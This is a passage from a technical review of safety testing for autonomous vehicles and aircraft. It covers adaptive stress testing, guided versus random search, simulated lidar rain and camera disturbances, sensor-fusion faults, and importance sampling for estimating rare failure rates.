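Guided search helps most when failures are rare and the score leads toward them. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tried to map the hazardous regions in driving tests. When four settings varied, random sampling found almost no hazardous points, and the map built from its samples scored only 0.029 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The map built from an optimiser's samples was clearly better. A review in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that PAFOT, a search method that looks more closely around near-misses, did better than random testing in CARLA.

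How the search is guided also matters. *TESTNAV* (2026) searched for combinations of input changes that harm a system's performance most while altering the input least. On a measure of how quickly a method finds the best trade-offs, random search scored 0.510, and a greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbouring combination, did only slightly better at 0.557. A search that kept a varied set of candidates scored 0.704.

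Rewarding variety can reduce the number of failures a search finds. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested applications including in-car assistants, and guided search found significantly more failures than random and combinatorial testing in most of 18 configurations. In one comparison, plain guided search found 196 failures on average, while two variants that also rewarded variety found 143 and 147.

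Guided search can also do worse than random testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure in well-trained control software. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and making a humanoid robot walk. In each task, fewer than three in a thousand random tests found a failure. Three of the methods relied largely on the reward, a score of how well the software did its task, and looked for failures where it was low. The table gives averages over 20 repeats.

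| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Hill | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz (reward-guided) | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz (reward-guided) | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD (reward-guided) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards could not guide the search, and the methods that relied on them needed three to five times as many tests as random sampling. On the spacecraft task, some safe landings earned low rewards and drew the search away from the failures. Low rewards surrounded the failures only on the hill task, where MDPFuzz needed 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 random runs it received as a starting set. With those included, its total is close to the 2,177 tests that random testing needed.

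The last row is Lin and colleagues' own method. It places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones, while favouring the situations a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that starts out tilting. They call spreading tests evenly a "principled fallback" for when the hardest situations produce no failure and nobody knows where else to look. They also found that some failures clustered near the difficult situations while others were isolated elsewhere, and that spreading tests evenly reached the isolated ones. Because the method combines spreading with a good guess about which situations are hardest, its lead over random testing can't be credited to spreading alone. On the hill task the guess was slightly off, and the lead was smaller than on the pole and spacecraft tasks.

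Dreossi and colleagues found Inception-v3's only miss, an isolated failure, with evenly spread samples. It therefore makes sense to test an image classifier on evenly spread samples first and, if the scores vary, to start an optimiser from the lowest-scoring ones. Tuncali and colleagues did much the same with their covering array.

A search that concentrates on situations like those that have already failed can miss other failures. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, trained a model to predict which starting situations would make software fail. They tested situations the model flagged, along with a varying share drawn at random, and retrained it on the results. In a game in which predators chase prey, the model at first flagged 56 per cent of the failing situations in a separate test set, but only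 6 per cent of the situations it flagged really failed. After 150,000 tests with no random share, 35 per cent of the flagged situations failed, but the model flagged only 10 per cent of all failing situations. With half the tests drawn at random, 15 per cent of the flagged situations failed, and the model flagged 42 per cent of all failing situations. For a walking robot, the proportion of failing situations flagged fell from 41 per cent to 4 per cent with no random tests. In a third task, where agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, that proportion rose slightly with no random tests and far more when half were random.

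Yang and colleagues recommend choosing about a fifth of tests at random when tests are plentiful. Any share above zero ensures that the search would eventually reach every kind of failure that can occur in operation, although finding rare ones could take as long as it would with random testing alone. Neither their tasks nor those of Lin and colleagues involved camera images, so the best share for a perception system may be different. A tester who needs only one counterexample to start debugging can do without random tests, but someone who wants to know where a vehicle's failures lie should still include them.

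## How does adaptive stress testing look for the most likely failure?

The optimisers described so far choose all the settings of a run, simulate it to the end and then look at its score. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead chooses disturbances one time step at a time. Its goal also differs, as it looks for the most likely run that fails, whatever its robustness value. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because merely finding a failure is not very informative. Some failure is almost always possible on the road, since an oncoming car can swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment.

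### One disturbance at a time

AST treats the test as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. A program called the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Reinforcement learning* methods train the agent, through repeated trials, to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward. In AST the agent controls the driver's surroundings and sensors, instead of being the driver as in most work on self-driving cars, and it receives the most reward when the driver fails. In the running example, the agent decides for each image whether the network misses the lead car.

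The agent needs only four functions from the simulator, which Delecki and colleagues define as follows:

- *Initialise* returns the simulation to its starting state.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step and returns the likelihood of that disturbance.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run has reached its time limit.
- *IsFailure* reports whether the system under test has failed.

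Some simulators hide their state and don't let an outside program set the disturbances directly. The agent can choose *random seeds* instead. A seed is a number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the same seed in the same state always produces the same disturbance. The agent can therefore return to any point in a run by replaying the seeds that led there, without knowing which disturbances they produce. Lee and colleagues needed this to test aviation software that came as a compiled program with a hidden state.

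### Why the rewards add up to a likelihood

At each step, Delecki and colleagues give the agent a reward of

- 0, if the system has failed;
- log p(a), if the run continues, where p(a) is the probability of the chosen disturbance under the disturbance model;
- −α, if the run ends without a failure, where α is a large number.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and then taking the logarithm:

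log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T) = log [p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T)].

If the disturbances are independent, the product in brackets is the probability of the whole sequence. A larger product has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the largest total reward is the most likely one.

Suppose the network in the running example misses each image independently with a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, each miss reduces the agent's reward by 4.6 and each detection reduces it by 0.01. Twelve misses in a row from the moment the lead car brakes violate the 2-metre rule, for a total reward of about −56. A ten-second run without any misses loses only 1 from its detections, but then incurs the penalty α. If α were 10, the agent would do best by never making the network miss the car. If α is 10,000, every failing run earns more reward than every safe one, and the agent can then improve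 only by finding a more likely failure.

A constant penalty punishes the agent as much for a near miss as for an uneventful run. Lee and colleagues therefore set the penalty to the closest distance between the aircraft in their test, and later versions for cars add a similar term.

Delecki and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reward with a simple disturbance model, in which each lidar point on one car disappears independently with probability 0.1. A pattern with n of m points missing then has probability 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m−n). AST found that removing 15 points was enough to make the perception system predict that the car would drive the opposite way. An attack that repeatedly targets the points a detector relies on most removed 112. For the same m, each further removal replaces a factor of 0.9 with one of 0.1, making the pattern nine times less likely. The pattern with 15 missing points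 is therefore 9⁹⁷, or about 4 × 10⁹², times likelier than the one with 112. This ratio depends on the assumption of independence. If dirt on the sensor blocks a whole patch at once, losing 112 points might be almost as likely as losing 15.

### Tree search and neural networks

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree whose branches are the disturbances tried so far. Each iteration begins at the start of the run. At every branching point, the search follows the branch with the largest value of

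Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward that followed this branch, n is how often the search has taken it, N is how often the search has visited the branching point, and c is a constant. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a point that isn't yet in the tree, it adds the point, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update Q along the path.

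Sensor noise varies continuously, so every random draw is new. Without a limit, the search would keep adding branches and never return to any one often enough to judge it. *Progressive widening* adds a branch at a point visited N times only if that point has fewer than kN^w branches. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and w = 0.85, which allows about 25 branches after 100 visits.

*Deep reinforcement learning* instead trains a neural network to choose disturbances. In a common version, the network takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances, and the agent samples the next one from it. After each batch of runs, training makes the disturbances that led to high rewards more probable. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar states, whereas a tree search has to visit each of them.

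Training takes time, however. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a camera-guided aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. Tree search took 1 to 6 hours but covered only one starting position. Deep reinforcement learning took 24 to 36 hours, but the trained network could start from many positions.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) chose a neural network for the same reason when they tested a ship's collision avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their network also retains information from earlier observations, which helps when part of the simulator's state is not visible. They report that the trained agent worked in different traffic situations and could be adapted to another version of the avoidance system.

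### Aircraft on a collision course

Lee and four co-authors introduced AST in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. In the 2018 paper, the agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. A failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

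Tree search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, and it found none. As with the truck, the 18 and 25 per cent are not failure rates. The aircraft encounters also began in positions likely to lead to a failure.

Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so a pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three were told to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

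Lee and colleagues also looked for cases where the new system did worse than the old one. Their *differential* AST runs a simulator for each system and gives both the same seeds. The agent gains reward when the system under test fails and loses reward when the baseline fails, so it looks for disturbances that make only the system under test fail. Starting from 2,700 encounters, it found 28 failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided and, with the roles reversed, 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Some of the 28 resulted from a deliberate choice to have ACAS X issue alerts later so that fewer would be unnecessary.

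A car maker could use the same method to check whether a retrained detector fails where the old one did not. But once the two vehicles start to behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators. An engineer should therefore check whether the software or the disturbances caused the different outcome.

### The first tests on a car

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied AST to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* and compared the two kinds of solver. A simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of their position and speed. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely crash, and cost is the number of calls to the Step function.

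| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: reward | Tree search: calls | Deep learning: reward | Deep learning: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane | −131 | 491 million | −62 | 0.8 million |
| One, 4 metres from the middle of the lane | −38 | 1.85 million | −1.7 | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | −161 | 1,610 million | −52 | 1 million |

Deep reinforcement learning found the more likely crash every time. Tree search chose seeds and could not set the sensor noise to exactly zero, so small amounts of noise added up over the run. Even when Koren and colleagues left the noise out of the calculation, tree search still scored lower, at −71, −15 and −104.

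The difference in computation is less clear. Koren and colleagues say that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent as many calls as tree search, but it needed 43 per cent as many when the single pedestrian started 4 metres away. They also multiplied the average number of calls for a tree search by 100, to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single search took on average 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million calls to find a collision in the three scenarios. Counting only a single search, tree search needed far fewer calls than deep learning in the 4-metre case, although it found a less likely crash.

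A penalty that grew with the distance between car and pedestrian helped both solvers. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that without such help the reward can lead the agent away from failures. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, and log p(a) penalises each one. The agent may therefore learn to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a failure, and longer runs make the problem harder.

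Their remedy, Go-Explore, keeps a collection of points reached in earlier runs, returns to one of them by replaying its actions, and explores from there. Without the distance term, it found crashes in scenarios where both other solvers found none. Koren and Kochenderfer then found more likely versions of these crashes by training a network from the last step of a failing run and gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning.

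### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

In two of the three situations at the crossing, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had moved towards the car. Only the crash that began 4 metres away revealed a fault in the vehicle, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. AST's reward counted any collision as a failure, regardless of who was to blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to discourage crashes that the vehicle could not avoid and, separately, repeats of the same crash.

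To account for blame, they counted a crash as a failure only if the vehicle had broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for more than a chosen share of the run. They also used that share, instead of distance, to guide the search. With the original reward, the vehicle was not at fault in the most common type of crash, but with the new reward it behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

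This result differs from that of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, whose optimiser did worse when it targeted the same rules directly. One possible reason is that Corso and colleagues still required a collision, so the agent could not succeed by breaking a rule harmlessly.

To get more varied crashes, Corso and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for each failure. The bonus was proportional to the average distance between the paths in that failure and those in failures already found. They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians. With the original reward, all 25 failures that AST returned involved a pedestrian coming too close to a stopped car. With the bonus, 15 were still this kind, but in 4 the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed the first too closely.

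The bonus may lead the agent to choose an unusual failure over a more likely one. It also compares only where the cars and pedestrians went, so if the car hits a pedestrian in the same place because of glare in one run and rain in another, the two crashes count as the same.

### What "most likely" depends on

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that knowing the most likely failure sets an upper limit on how likely any other failure can be. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that adaptive stress testing can settle on one that is only more likely than similar failures.

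That seems to have happened in the taxiing experiment. When Julian and colleagues let the agent use only full-strength image disturbances, which changed pixels by up to 3.5 per cent of their range, tree search found a failure in which the aircraft left the taxiway after 21 steps, with a log-likelihood of −148. When they added weaker disturbances, tree search over the larger set of choices returned a less likely failure, which took 46 steps and had a log-likelihood of −250, even though the shorter one was still available.

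Even the ranking of these two failures depends on the unit of measurement, because p(a) is a probability density when the disturbance is continuous. The published figures match a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for pixel changes in per cent. Writing the same changes as fractions adds 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to the log-likelihood of every step. The 46-step failure then scores −38 and the 21-step failure −51, which reverses their order. This problem doesn't arise when runs have equal length, or when disturbances are yes-or-no, such as a missed image. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues avoid it by scoring each disturbance by its distance from the average, relative to the usual spread, but the total is then no longer a log-likelihood.

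The disturbance model matters even more. Some of the aircraft failures involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these failures even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Sitorus and colleagues report that in earlier tests of ships, agents that changed a vessel's acceleration at short, fixed intervals produced jerky, unrealistic courses. Their own agent instead picks waypoints for the other ships to follow.

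In the running example, if the network misses each image independently with a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of twelve misses in a row is 10⁻²⁴. If each miss instead raises the chance of missing the next image to one half, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the failure would occur about once in every 200,000 times the lead car brakes to a stop.

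## What has adaptive stress testing found in lidar and camera perception?

The running example assumes that the network misses some images. Two studies used AST to look for such errors in working perception software. Delecki and colleagues disturbed lidar scans of city traffic, and Julian and colleagues disturbed images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. In both studies AST caused more failures than random disturbances did, and in the aircraft study it led the researchers to a particular weakness of the network.

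### Rain added to recorded scans

Delecki and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, divided into 20-second scenes. Each scene has 20 lidar scans a second and labels giving the true positions of other vehicles. They added simulated rain to the 123 clear-weather scenes in the validation set, which developers keep out of training. The system they tested had three stages. PointPillars, a neural network that sorts each scan into vertical columns, detected the objects. AB3DMOT tracked them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted position with a new measurement. CoverNet, another neural network, predicted each vehicle's path by choosing from a fixed set of candidates.

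The rain came from LISA, a program that Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) describe in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. For each point in a clear scan, LISA calculates how strong the echo of the lidar's laser pulse would be in rain:

ρ e^(−2αR) / R²,

where R is the distance, ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, and α measures how quickly the rain weakens the beam. The factor of 2 is there because the light crosses the rain twice. By an approximate formula for α that Kilic and colleagues use as a check, rain of 40 millimetres an hour takes about 16 per cent off an echo from 25 metres away and about half off one from 100 metres.

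LISA also places random droplets in the beam and picks the one with the strongest echo. If neither the droplet nor the surface returns enough light for the sensor to detect, LISA deletes the point. If the droplet's echo is stronger than the surface's, LISA moves the point to the droplet, which is usually close to the sensor. Otherwise LISA keeps the point on the surface but adds a random error to its distance, an error that tends to be larger when the echo is weak. Heavy rain therefore removes points from distant cars, creates false points near the sensor and makes the remaining distances less accurate.

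Delecki and colleagues changed LISA so that a random seed determines its samples and it returns the log-likelihood of each one. Tree search then ran for up to 2,000 iterations per scene to find a likely failure. In one experiment it could choose rain of 20, 30 or 40 millimetres an hour, and in another 5, 10 or 15. A tracking failure was again a lost vehicle or a position error above 2 metres. For a prediction failure, CoverNet's five most confident paths now all had to end more than 15 metres off. Errors that the system also made without rain did not count.

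The study compared tree search with random draws of the same rain and with Iterative Salience Occlusion, an attack that removes the points the detector relies on most until it misses a vehicle.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Average number of observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, heavy rain | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Tree search, light rain | 31.7% | 8.6 |
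| Random search, light rain | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Point-removal attack | 69.1% | 5.8 |

In heavy rain, tree search found failures in twice as many scenes as random search. In light rain the lead was smaller, 39 scenes to 27. Both methods ran the same number of iterations, but tree search took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so the gap might be narrower with equal computing time. As with the truck, the percentages are not failure rates, because a scene counts if a single rain pattern out of thousands causes a failure. The random search results are more worrying, because in about a quarter of the scenes, 2,000 or fewer ordinary draws of heavy rain were enough to cause a failure.

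All the failures in the table were tracking failures, because the rain degraded the detections and the tracker lost the vehicle before its predicted path could go wrong. Delecki and colleagues therefore reran the light-rain search and counted only prediction failures. Tree search found them in 29.3 per cent of scenes, random search in 21.9 per cent, and the attack in none.

The attack succeeded most often in the main experiment, but it removed an average of 8.1 per cent of the points on the vehicle involved, compared with a published figure of 0.04 per cent for tree search in heavy rain. The lower figure is hard to accept as it stands, because a car with 1,000 points would lose less than half a point on average. Either the unit is a misprint or most of these tree-search failures involved no lost points on the car. The second explanation would be surprising, since Kilic and colleagues found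 that missing points harm detectors more than anything else LISA does.

The smaller experiment, in which AST reversed a car's predicted path by removing 15 points, shows more clearly what a sequential search can find. The car was turning left and gradually leaving view. AST left the first scans alone and removed all 15 points from the front of the car in the third. PointPillars still detected the car but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, which led CoverNet to predict the reversed path. The attack, by contrast, spread its 112 removals over every scan, so PointPillars never detected the car and CoverNet had no path to predict. A test that checked only whether the car was detected would have missed the failure AST found.

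However, the most likely pattern is not typical. In this experiment each point had a one in ten chance of disappearing, so a car with 200 points would usually lose about 20 per scan. Losing none is the most likely single pattern, but it would happen less than once in a billion scans. AST found the failure that needs the fewest missing points, which helps in judging how fragile the system is, but real scans with this disturbance would look quite different.

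### How realistic is the rain?

PointPillars is unusually sensitive to LISA's simulated rain. Kilic and colleagues tested several detectors on KITTI, another public driving dataset, and scored them by average precision, which rises from 0 to 100 as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For moderately difficult cars, the rain reduced PointPillars' score from 75 to 29 and PV-RCNN's from 79 to 56. They attribute the difference to PointPillars' columns, because losing a few points can empty a column. Delecki and colleagues might therefore have found fewer failures with another detector.

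The choice of rain simulator matters at least as much. On data from the self-driving company Waymo, a detector called SECOND scored 58 in clear weather and 40 in real rain. It scored 29 in rain simulated by LISA, and 51 and 11 in rain from two older simulators. The scenes differed, and the amount of rain may have as well, so we can't tell from these scores which simulator is most accurate. Kilic and colleagues say that finding out would require scans of the same objects in the same positions with and without real rain, which no public dataset had.

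*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports that bad weather in CARLA mainly affects the camera, while the lidar keeps working as if the air were clear, and uses LISA to add the missing effects on lidar. Without such an addition, a tester who increases the rain in CARLA learns almost nothing about lidar. For fog, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) finds no established standard for simulating its effect on lidar. *WeatherGen* (2025) trains a generative model on real bad-weather scans, and its output is closer to real data than that of the simulators it was compared with. But AST also needs a likelihood for each disturbance, which Delecki and colleagues could get from LISA because it draws from known distributions.

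*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of artificial rain at a German test site, where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31. In another experiment it cites, lidar returns from a target fell as the rain grew heavier but partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, apparently because different nozzles made different drops. Rain rate alone therefore describes a disturbance poorly, whether the rain is sprayed or simulated.

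### An aircraft pushed off the taxiway

Julian and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Once a second, a program cropped the camera image and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale. A small neural network used this image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turned the two estimates into a rudder command.

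Julian and colleagues first ran 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions, starting the aircraft up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. The controller worked well in these simulations. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average, and never much more than a metre.

Julian and colleagues then used AST to look for image disturbances that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. Even these tiny images have 128 pixels, too many for tree search to vary separately, so the agent chose only the disturbance's strength and whether it should push the aircraft left or right. Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks, then calculated which pixel changes up to that strength would move the rudder command furthest. Marabou needs the network's weights, so this was not a pure black-box search. Marabou was also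 essential to the result, because when they instead used the most effective of 5,000 random patterns, with changes of up to 0.035 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

The table shows the tree searches in which the agent could choose the direction but always had to use full strength.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images until the aircraft left the taxiway | Log-likelihood |
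|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found | – |
| 0.027 | no failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

Changes of 0.028, under 3 per cent of the range from black to white, were enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. But the strongest disturbance, 0.040, gave the most likely failure. The agent's penalty per image is 8.9 at 0.040 and 4.8 at 0.028, but the stronger disturbance needed 11 images rather than 26, so its total penalty was lower. A search for the most likely failure therefore doesn't necessarily find the one with the gentlest disturbances.

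Because the two runs differ in length, which one ranks as more likely again depends on whether the pixel changes are written in per cent or as fractions. Tail probabilities don't depend on the units, and they rank the shorter run as more likely. Under the bell curve that fits the published figures, the probability of eleven changes in a row of at least 0.040 is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and that of 26 in a row of at least 0.028 is about 10⁻⁶⁰. Independent changes would practically never produce either run, so these probabilities rank the failures but don't show that either is a practical danger.

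The more useful result was how the aircraft left the taxiway. At 0.040, the disturbances pushed it steadily left until it was off. At 0.035, a steady push was too weak, so the search found disturbances that turned the aircraft right first, then sharply left across the centreline and over the far edge. When the agent could choose among six disturbances, including weaker ones, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it had enough momentum to leave.

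In the 0.035 run, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, and disturbances within the same pixel limit changed the rudder command far more there than they had before. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network was easier to fool where it could see less paint, so they repeated the disturbance strategy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not. The study is convincing because it used one improbable run to form a hypothesis about the network and then tested it. An engineer could respond to the result by, for instance, adding training images from the gaps. Julian and colleagues suggest studying a second camera on the left wing.

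### What the two studies leave out

The lidar study replays recorded drives, so it can show that the system lost a car, but not that a collision would follow. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied a fixed list of 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recordings, then added those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a city street. Some disturbances that seemed mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while others that badly degraded the network's output had little visible effect on the driving. Lost lidar detections, which Delecki and colleagues searched for, only weakly predicted failures of the whole vehicle.

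Both AST studies also treat the disturbance at each step as independent of the one before. This is reasonable for single raindrops. A typical drop falls about 30 centimetres between two scans, and LISA's laser beam is less than 8 centimetres wide at 25 metres, so each pulse meets different drops. But spray behind a lorry or a film of water on the sensor lasts for many scans. On a taxiway, a puddle or a skid mark would alter several images in related ways, and Julian and colleagues leave such disturbances to future work. If errors persist from one step to the next, these scores make long failures look much less likely than they are.

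### Sensor faults and fusion

Many vehicles combine a camera with lidar so that one can make up for the other, which is called sensor fusion. Most recent tests of fusion use fixed disturbances instead of searching for the worst case. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), for example, switches off the lidar, blanks out camera views or adds one of five kinds of simulated weather. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) removes 90 per cent of the lidar points and shows that a clean camera still helps the system find objects.

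Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) search adaptively in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a closed-loop simulator with 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the details of each fault, such as the angle of a misaligned lidar, to bring the vehicle closer to a collision and further from its normal path. They also ran every scenario without the fault and counted a violation only if that run was safe. Because the search ignores likelihood, it is falsification rather than AST.

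The experiment ran 100 scenarios for each fault and was repeated ten times. A tilted lidar caused 95 violations on average, and the least harmful lidar fault caused 51. The worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34, and a tilted camera caused fewer than one. Violations included blocking other traffic, breaking traffic rules and failing to arrive, so these are not crash counts. The counts also depend on how severe the search could make each fault. Random sampling of the fault settings found fewer violations but still identified every harmful type of lidar fault.

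Sensor fusion could not correct errors about colour, because lidar can't detect the colour of a light. When the camera's white balance shifted towards red, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red ones and stopped. Fusion also gave little protection against strong light, which blinded both sensors at once. Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Between 60 and 92 per cent of those violations recurred, depending on the fault.

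### Detections that arrive too late

A correct detection can still cause a failure if it comes late. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured how long lidar detection takes in Apollo and in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Apollo took 116 milliseconds per scan on average, but the nuScenes recordings supply a scan every 50 milliseconds, so Apollo skipped more than half the scans. This may help explain why lidar faults did so much more damage than camera faults, since Apollo's fusion waits for the lidar before it adds the camera's detections.

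Detection takes longer when there are more objects to find. Pham and colleagues used this to slow detectors by adding stray points beside objects, copying cars or moving them closer together. They made fixed changes rather than searching adaptively. The largest average slowdown was only 11.5 milliseconds, and predicted paths changed little. But in a closed-loop simulation with Autoware, four extra cars in the next lane raised the share of scans that took over 100 milliseconds from 13.8 to 23 per cent, and the vehicle stopped permanently instead of changing lanes. After enough skipped scans, the tracker treated some cars as gone and then as new arrivals with no history, which led to poor predictions and constant replanning.

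Some driving systems tolerate more delay than others. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added fixed delays in closed-loop tests. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, its vehicles completed more than 90 per cent of their routes, but at 200 milliseconds they completed almost none and collided on at least 83 per cent. In a similar test, *SWIFT* (2026) found a more gradual decline, from a driving score of 76 at 100 milliseconds to 50 at 500 and 11 at 1,000. Its vehicle also made fewer decisions per second as the delay grew, so delay alone may not explain the drop.

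*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested a case close to the running example, again without an adaptive search. When the lead car vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the collisions happened after the lead car reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. In the running example, a 0.6-second delay would still leave a 13-metre gap, so the vehicles that crashed must have had less room or braked less effectively.

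## How likely is a perception-induced failure, and can rare-event sampling tell?

A counterexample shows that a vehicle can fail, but a maker deciding whether to release it also needs to know how often it will. Rare-event sampling makes failures common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. This can cut the number of runs by a factor of thousands. The estimate still depends on the disturbance model, which is hard to get right for perception.

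### What it costs to count failures

Let μ be the probability that a run fails. In random sampling, each run scores 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of this average divided by μ:

√(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ), when μ is small.

Nμ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10 per cent, and 10,000 give 1 per cent. Innes and Ramamoorthy use a failure probability of one in a million, which requires 10¹⁰ runs for an error of 1 per cent. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds a run, that would take one machine about 15,000 years, or cost about $157 million in rented computing. An error of 30 per cent would still require 11 million runs.

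### Drawing from a different distribution

*Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are common, instead of the disturbance model p. It relies on a simple identity:

μ = Σ 1{x fails} p(x) = Σ 1{x fails} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x),

with integrals in place of sums for continuous disturbances. The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it as

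μ̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

The ratio p/q is the run's *weight*. A failing run that q produces a thousand times as often as p does has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failing run that p can.

In the running example, if the network misses one image in 100 independently, the probability that it misses all of the first twelve images after the lead car brakes is 10⁻²⁴, as worked out earlier. If the proposal raises the probability of missing each of these images to 0.95, about 54 of 100 runs fail. Each failed run has a weight of (0.01/0.95)¹², or 1.85 × 10⁻²⁴, so the 100 runs give an estimate of about 10⁻²⁴ with a relative error of about 9 per cent. Random sampling would need about 10²⁶ runs for the same relative error.

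The ideal proposal is

q*(x) = 1{x fails} p(x)/μ,

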